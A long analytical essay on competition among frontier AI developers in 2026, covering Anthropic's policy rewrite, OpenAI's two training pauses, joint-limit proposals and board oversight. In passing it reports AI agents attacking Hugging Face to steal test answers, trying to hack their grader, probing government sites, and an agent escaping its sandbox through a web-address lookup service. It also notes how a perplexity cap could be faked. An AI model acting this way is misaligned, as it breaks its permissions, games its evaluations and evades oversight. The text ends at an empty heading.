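Anthropic now commits itself only to what it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do. For AI that could greatly speed up AI research, for example, it recommends that every frontier developer show that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development, test Claude's behavior thoroughly and publish reports on all of this. None of these promises commits it to a particular level of safety. However, it expects to meet its own recommendations for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons.

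Anthropic's main explanation is that the risk depends on every developer. It wrote that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Frontier Voices' *Competition* records that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement.

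Some of Anthropic's other reasons have little to do with rivals. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it couldn't meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company without rivals would face both problems too, but it could wait until someone solved them. A company with close rivals risks falling behind if it waits, so competition is a better explanation for Anthropic giving up the pause than for the rest of the rewrite.

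Competition hadn't yet forced Anthropic to choose, however. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the burden of its existing safeguards had been reasonable. It gave up the pledge because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome later. Changing it early was at least more honest than waiting until it was about to apply. But a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, since the company would hardly need the promise otherwise.

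### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Under these commitments, a model is "highly capable" if it could, for instance, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
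| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to slow down when it is ahead suggests competitive pressure more than a wish for control. But Anthropic may rarely have to keep this promise, because the median leader has kept its lead for only about seven weeks. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview while it was ahead in hacking, though its concern was cyberattacks, not AI that speeds up research.

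Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models, and for each there is an independent 80% chance of strong evidence that it is careful. The chance of having such evidence for all five is only 33%. If rivals are close and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it feared, none of the three commitments requires it to delay.

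Competition explains why Anthropic wanted an exception to the pause, but not why it reversed the default. It could have kept the pause as its default and made an exception for a reckless rival. The 2024 version already had such an exception in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have needed evidence that a rival was reckless before it could continue, whereas now it has to stop only if there is evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. Developers know little about one another's unreleased models, so there will often be no clear evidence either way, and Anthropic can then continue.

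Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the safeguards Anthropic would need to keep risk acceptable. Under the new policy, Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to the risk other developers create anyway. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The argument gets easier to make as rivals get more dangerous, and every developer could make it at the same time.

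In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards in the same month the standard took effect. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before the standard took effect.

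Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026, and kept the commitments about competitors.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had allowed for the same problem in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more careful than the other developer.

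OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because it applies only after a rival's release, which outsiders can observe. But the exception could still let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more careful than the rival. Another developer with the same clause could then drop to 45 too. The requirement to judge the overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

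The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. Google wrote that its use of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow development alone without help from regulators.

All three leading developers have thus reserved the right to do less on safety if others do less. This is good evidence that they all feel competitive pressure. The clauses also add to that pressure, because each company can see that it can't count on the other two to show restraint.

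### How long testing takes

It is hard to measure how much competition shortens safety testing. Google's four releases in seven weeks, for example, don't show how long it tested each model, because several teams can test different models at once and AI can do some of the work.

Anthropic's experience with biology illustrates how hard it can be to determine a model's risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

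A company without rivals could postpone its next model until a trial was over, but a company with close rivals has to fit the trial between releases or the results will be about an old model. Anthropic's account supports the claim that developers release models faster than the slowest tests can be completed. Anthropic doesn't say how long the trial or its own testing took, however, so its account can't be used to estimate how much testing developers have cut.

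### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers that its agents are attacking the AI company Hugging Face |
| Late July | It pauses part of its training for two weeks |
| August 7 | It finds that an unreleased model, Astra, may have "Critical" hacking ability, and slows work on it |
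| Early September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | Another agent gets out of its test environment |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| By October 24 | It resumes training |

OpenAI's first pause covered only part of its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, and many jobs involving Astra couldn't restart until they met stricter security rules. Other research continued, and Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest level since at least January 2025.

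OpenAI acted partly because of an earlier promise. Fortune's report on the August announcement explains that the company's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development of any model that reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI kept the kind of promise that Anthropic had withdrawn less than six months earlier, even though its rivals were just as close. But the delay was short, and OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after the finding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now plans to change the framework.

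OpenAI's second pause was broader than the first, covering all use of its most capable models as well as training. It followed the escape on September 20 of an agent that was taking a test of information search and wasn't supposed to have internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the agent found a service for looking up web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The escape was embarrassing because OpenAI had told reporters in August that it had improved security. The pause lasted about four weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

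Four weeks is more than half of the seven weeks that a typical leader stays on top. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman argue for limits that every developer would share. They write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They have a reason to emphasize this, because it supports their case for shared rules. However much the pause set OpenAI back, the company was still near the top of the rankings in November.

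The extra monitoring is a more lasting burden. OpenAI now monitors the training and testing of its strongest models for signs of unauthorized activity, and it estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skipped it could do about a fifth more of the same work with the same chips. OpenAI accepted this disadvantage without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

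Anthropic didn't join the first pause. It said its safeguards already prevented the kinds of behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents.

Shortly before the second pause, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). The pause is consistent with that, but it may also have been good for business. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies and searched government websites in unauthorized ways, and that lawmakers were already pressing developers to slow down. A company in that position would usually pause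 whatever its motives, and even one that wanted to control the world with AI would stop to fix an AI that disobeyed.

### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Frontier Voices reports that Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and that 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon the same week and replaced Anthropic on the military's classified networks.

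This is roughly what the competitive account predicts. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon on principle, and OpenAI took the business within days. Whether the refusal achieved anything depends on OpenAI's terms. According to TechRadar, Altman insists that the same two limits apply, but many people thought OpenAI was willing to overlook them to some degree. If Altman is right, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had refused to accept from Anthropic, and Anthropic's stand may even have helped OpenAI get them. If he is wrong, the refusal mainly changed which company supplied the AI.

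Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon. In the quarter after the dispute, it took in far more than it spent on computing, so losing the Pentagon as a customer didn't cripple it. Pausing training until its safeguards were ready might have crippled it. That may be why the company could stand up to the Pentagon and give up its pledge in the same month. Competitive pressure shouldn't be treated as constant, because a company can feel very little of it in one decision and a great deal in another.

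The refusal is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic wants control. A company that decides what an army may do with its AI exercises some control, even if most people would agree with its limits. Anthropic was asking for a veto over two uses, which is far less than running the army, but it kept the final say over those uses.

### What employees say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have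 one, Axios reports.

Coxon gave up his job to make this statement, and Hubinger criticized his own employer, so both are more believable than an executive who praises caution in general. They agree that the companies are moving too fast but differ somewhat on blame, because a company trying its best is presumably under pressure, while one that gambles with people's lives has made a choice. Neither offers evidence about what Anthropic would do without rivals.

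OpenAI also lost several safety staff. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had quit by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed. Its two pauses support the second claim.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was reportedly told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't settle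 this without seeing the messages. If Korbak is right, OpenAI punished contact with an outside evaluator without being forced to by a competitor.

OpenAI's lobbying is also hard to blame on rivals. New York legislator Alex Bores has pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. An audit requirement would also apply to its American competitors, though OpenAI might object that the rules are badly written or wouldn't cover foreign developers. The company told Axios it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

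### How much room developers have

Competition best explains why developers won't promise to stop for as long as safety requires. At the recent pace, the lead would change about seven times during a one-year pause. Even a developer that didn't want control would have good reason not to make that promise.

Competitive pressure is a much weaker explanation for skipping precautions that take only weeks. OpenAI stopped using its best models for about a month, used a noticeable share of its computing power for monitoring, and remained one of the leaders. Other developers could presumably withstand similar delays. Under its February policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days, but it doesn't promise to wait for their comments before its board reviews the report. Waiting would take about as long as OpenAI's second pause.

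## The 2026 proposals for joint limits

A developer that can't risk stopping alone for a year might still accept a stop that also binds its rivals. If competition determines how fast AGI is developed, the leading developers should want such a limit. People at Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly proposed one in the second half of 2026. Their proposals grew more detailed about what to measure but said much less about who would enforce the limit.

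### From an option to a petition

Anthropic began in June with research on how much of its own work AI was doing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude already wrote most of the code the company was adding to its products and tools, and that Anthropic argued the world had no way to deliberately slow this acceleration. Anthropic called for the option to pause, but this set no limit that anyone could check, and the company gave up nothing by asking. Amodei went a little further the same month when he wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). That would at least let the government make a decision about Anthropic's models.

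A few days after Anthropic's call, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post proposing an international organization to coordinate the leading AI projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* quotes them as saying it should be capable of "slowing frontier development when needed". The organization would presumably set the limits and check them, and OpenAI would lose some say over its own pace, but only once governments had created it. The post also listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's core goals. Although these positions look inconsistent, a company under competitive pressure would hold both, because it has to keep up with its rivals until somebody stops them all.

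The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. It asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It didn't ask any company to slow down, or say who should decide when to slow down or how inspectors would check compliance. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later.

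OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count of signatures from that evening alongside each company's employee count on LinkedIn. The signers included 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind, or about one employee in ten, one in thirty and one in fifty, respectively. Senior staff were much more likely to sign than these shares suggest, and Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist all signed. Mowshowitz found SpaceX's AI division conspicuously missing.

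Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, thought the petition's signatories should have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. He complained that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares but thought the word "stop" would have lost the petition many signatures. If he is right, the petition is good evidence that people at rival companies feel the same pressure, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit. Leicht (2026) makes a similar point about the whole debate in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, arguing that it is easy to say you want to pace frontier development and much harder to defend one of the flawed ways of doing it.

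### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because studying the risks of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But AI had since begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety research.

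His first step was for each developer to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. The second step was for developers in democracies to agree, with government support, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

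In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation, including audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic had by then started working with embedded evaluators. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

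Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that Anthropic broke a promise, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Even so, Anthropic has let outsiders see work it would normally hide, and they could embarrass it. It did this before any rival had agreed to do the same.

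### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's November proposals were about what to measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts the next fragment of two passages, giving the correct fragment a probability of 50% in the first and 12.5% in the second. The geometric mean of the two is 25%, so its perplexity is 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely fragments. Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss and which is about 1.39 in this example.

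Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, gives OpenAI's losses for the first time. They were measured on the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

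Pachocki wanted developers to promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the developers would agree on the limits and check one another's safety claims, but that Pachocki didn't propose a first limit. He acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Disclosing this was a real sacrifice, but a small one compared with stopping development.

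Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, which is more than any other developer offered to give up. They also wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed people, but as Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

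### Kaplan's objection

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's losses and offered to work on shared measures, but warned against relying on this one.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A limit on perplexity restricts only pretraining, so a developer that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

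A model trained to get high scores may learn to get them in ways its developer didn't want. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, and Amodei says they also tried to hack the system grading them. Training a model only to predict text does much less to encourage such behavior.

A perplexity limit could miss large gains in capability, as it would have with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and the later o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss. A rule against losses below 0.90 would have allowed all three. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

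In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap. Among models with public weights, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behaved the same way, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov isn't sure they would. Developers that could improve their models only through reinforcement learning would probably get better at it.

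Developers could also fake a high perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model gives a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one. Developers would also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once if it ended.

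Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They note that Pachocki had also listed progress outside pretraining as a problem. Pachocki and Kaplan therefore disagree less than their exchange suggests. Anthropic probably wasn't merely trying to block a limit, since it published its own losses, although a delay would have suited it because it had the top-ranked model when Kaplan wrote.

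| Proposal | Who would set the limit | Who would check it | What the proposer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Not yet a limit | Tools still to be developed | Nothing yet |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | An international organization | Presumably the same organization | Some say over its pace, once the organization exists |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Left open | Tools still to be developed | Nothing yet |
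| Amodei, September and November | Developers with government support, then legislation | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Privacy, immediately |
| Pachocki, November 22 | Developers together | Developers, checking one another | Secrecy about OpenAI's losses |
| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | Developers together, with society deciding how far AI may go | Nobody named | Progress past limits not yet set |
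| Kaplan, December 4 | Left open, with loss as one possible measure | Embedded evaluators | Secrecy about Anthropic's losses |

### The cartel explanation

Cory Doctorow argues that the companies want to end competition with each other and to be protected from Chinese open-weight models. Customers can easily switch models, so a developer has to keep paying for better ones just to keep the customers it has, and the Chinese models threaten to take those customers at lower prices. In his account, the companies use safety as an excuse because neither aim would appeal to the public. His explanation doesn't require anyone to be afraid of AI.

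A hypothetical example shows how developers could profit from a joint limit. Suppose three equally good developers each earn $20 billion a year and spend $15 billion of it on research and training, leaving $5 billion. A developer that halved this spending alone would lose its customers to the other two. If all three halved it, customers would have no better alternative, and each developer would keep $12.5 billion. The developers would therefore refuse to slow down alone but ask for a limit on everyone. They would do the same if they feared a catastrophe, so we can't tell from their support for a joint limit whether they are motivated by profit or fear.

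A cartel also has to deal with companies outside it. If the leading American developers stood still, open-weight models could catch up within months, so a developer that wanted cartel profits would need to restrain those models too. Amodei's plan fits this fairly well. He wants to keep the controls on chip exports to China, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But he also opposed banning Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google signed a letter defending open weights. If Doctorow's explanation were right, all three would at least have kept quiet.

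In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is suspicious of the timing of Amodei's call for a slower race, which came when Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry can restrain itself.

Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leader's models score 100, a follower's score 90, and both improve by 10 points a year. The follower is one year behind. If a speed limit lets everyone improve by only 5 points a year, the follower is two years behind, so the limit has doubled the lead in time. If instead nobody may go above 100, the follower catches up in a year. Pachocki's limit is a cap of this kind, which makes it harder to explain as an attempt to stay in front, though OpenAI could still pull ahead through reinforcement learning. Amodei's limit on the rate of progress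 could protect Anthropic's lead if it applied equally to everyone, but not if it applied only to models above some level.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law restricts such agreements for much the same reason that Doctorow is suspicious of them. American companies generally may not agree with competitors to hold back products, because customers end up with worse products or higher prices. If three drugmakers privately agreed to delay a better painkiller for a year, they would probably be breaking the law even if they thought it needed more testing. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court did not accept this as a defense.

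Courts might treat an agreement to slow AI differently, but no company would want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July petition, also mentioned antitrust among the difficulties.

The legal risk is much smaller if the government imposes the limit, and companies are generally free to lobby for a law even when it would hurt their competitors. A developer that asks Washington for a limit may sincerely want everyone to slow down, or it may be taking the safest legal route to slowing its rivals, so the request is weak evidence that it wants oversight.

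OpenAI's November proposals are more open to legal challenge because the developers would agree on limits among themselves. Kaplan describes Pachocki's version as one that each developer could adopt on its own. That would be easier to defend in court, but each developer could also drop the limit on its own, which would make it little better than the promises Anthropic gave up in February.

### What the signatories believe

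Doctorow's account is least convincing about the people who signed the petition. Amodei sees at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe, which gives him an excellent reason to want a slower pace, regardless of profit. Leo Gao and Micah Carroll of OpenAI also signed. Gao wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no one was willing to leave unilaterally. Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". An indefinite ban would destroy most of an AI company's value, so a cartel would have no use for one.

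Many of these fears are also older than the profits. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic launched. Brockman was warning Musk against a close race in early 2018, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Before Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, he, Altman and Brockman published a joint statement on governing superintelligence, in which they said the public should decide its limits democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This was in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face attack.

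Someone can worry about AI for a decade without wanting to slow it down all that time. By his own account, Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. He says he changed his mind because the models had become dangerous enough to be worth studying. That explanation is reasonable, but by then Anthropic had taken the lead, and a slower race would suit it better. Even if the signers are sincere and Doctorow is wrong about their motives, he could still be right that the resulting rules would protect the largest companies.

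### Words, lobbying and China

Lobbying is a better test of a developer's willingness to accept limits than an essay because it affects laws. Any joint limit would need outsiders to check it, and mandatory audits are a modest way to start, but OpenAI has resisted them in several states, if Alex Bores is right. It may have had a decent reason, such as not wanting a different set of auditors in every state. But its two November essays also left out any outside verifier, and The Rupture Brief notes that each developer would measure itself on its own private code. OpenAI seems more willing to accept a limit than to let outsiders check its compliance.

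Anthropic has gone further on checking, at least inside its own offices. The speed limit is its weak point, because it is hard to reconcile with the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company must automate AI research or lose to its rivals. The two positions are compatible if Amodei expects rivals to continue until a law stops them, but they also mean that Anthropic will keep doing what he warns about until then.

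The US government has responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that China would not pause. If so, limiting only American companies would eventually give Chinese companies the lead, and an American developer could reasonably oppose such a limit without wanting control. But even if China would not pause on its own, it might accept a limit that inspectors could verify on both sides. Some of the experts Nolan describes favor an agreement like those for nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and can check the other's compliance. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be much less than a shared limit, but these steps suggest that the two governments can agree on something.

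The government's refusal also makes the developers' offers less risky. A company that knows the US government won't ask China to stop can promise to stop if everyone else does, because it probably won't have to keep the promise.

Competitive pressure explains the proposals best, as the developers keep asking for limits on everyone while they continue to race. Amodei's version also has a denial motive, because it would slow developers in the democracies while keeping China behind. A wish for control is easier to see in what the proposals leave out than in what they include, since a developer that helps choose the limit and measures its own compliance keeps much of the final say. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic can pull other companies toward safer practices more forcefully when it leads, which gives even a well-intentioned developer a reason to stay ahead.

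### What a costly offer would look like

Karpf suggests one test when he observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. A delay would have been a costly sacrifice by one company while its rivals kept raising money, so competitive pressure is enough to explain why Anthropic didn't make it.

A more informative offer would require a large sacrifice from the developer only if its rivals joined. With the government's approval to avoid the antitrust problem, OpenAI or Anthropic could sign a contract that takes effect once the other leading developers sign it. The contract would state the first limit as a number, specify what has to happen before anyone may pass it, and cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a set of test data for all the companies to share, which would remove the need to trust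 scores from private code. The same body would need to inspect the training methods to catch cheating.

A joint limit would also need a penalty. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $3 billion by secretly exceeding the limit, and inspectors have a 60% chance of catching it. If each developer has deposited $5 billion that it loses when caught, its expected loss equals its gain, so the deposit has to be more than $5 billion. A developer that only feared falling behind could accept these terms, because its rivals would have the same money at stake, but one that wanted to decide the future of AI by itself would be giving up that chance.

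A would-be cartel might also sign, because it would still save money on research. To rule that out, the developers could agree to give their savings to independent safety researchers. In the earlier example, each would give $7.5 billion a year, leaving them with the same $5 billion as before.

Some steps don't require a contract or a rival's consent. OpenAI could support an audit law in the next state that proposes one, and both companies could let their evaluators publish findings without asking permission.

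## Who checks the few, and whether there should be fewer

A few people decide whether OpenAI supports an audit law and whether Anthropic lets its evaluators publish freely, so it matters who can overrule them. OpenAI's board is the only one that has fired the head of a leading developer, and it had to take him back within days.

### OpenAI's board and the test of 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. It had the legal right to do so, because a nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote. But Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

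An independent review concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of AI safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. Employees might support that more readily, though they would still have shares to protect. In this case, the employees' threat to leave worked because Microsoft was ready to hire them, so competition weakened the board even though the dispute wasn't about speed. The employees were also a powerful check, and could probably have forced Altman out by siding with the board. That check will weaken as AI takes over more of the research and companies need their staff less.

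In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it. OpenAI accepted conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) so that the state wouldn't object to the change. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, points out that this right isn't exclusive. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

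Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model passes the company's own tests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. These requests are better evidence of a working check than an unused written power would be, but it is unclear which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

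Not For Private Gain (2026) doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to one of its tests, but advised on June 27 that stopping the test "was not required". Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee. Its power to halt a release wouldn't have prevented the attack anyway, because the models were still in testing. It could have demanded other precautions, but only if it knew about the problem.

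Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the company did not want only obedient directors, but the nine who sit on both boards can still outvote him and the other director.

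Altman himself worries that too few people could control AI. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an August 2026 interview in which he said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". He also thought that people frightened of losing control of AI might give up too much liberty for safety, and so leave a few companies in charge. That fear is reasonable, since a rule that only a few trusted companies may build advanced AI would put those companies in charge.

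However, the public has little control over OpenAI. Voters and customers don't elect its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest to representing the public. For example, the foundation has to give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to surrender its right to appoint the company's directors. California can also take disputes over the agreement to court. These powers help keep the structure in place, but they don't give the public a say in what OpenAI builds.

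### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

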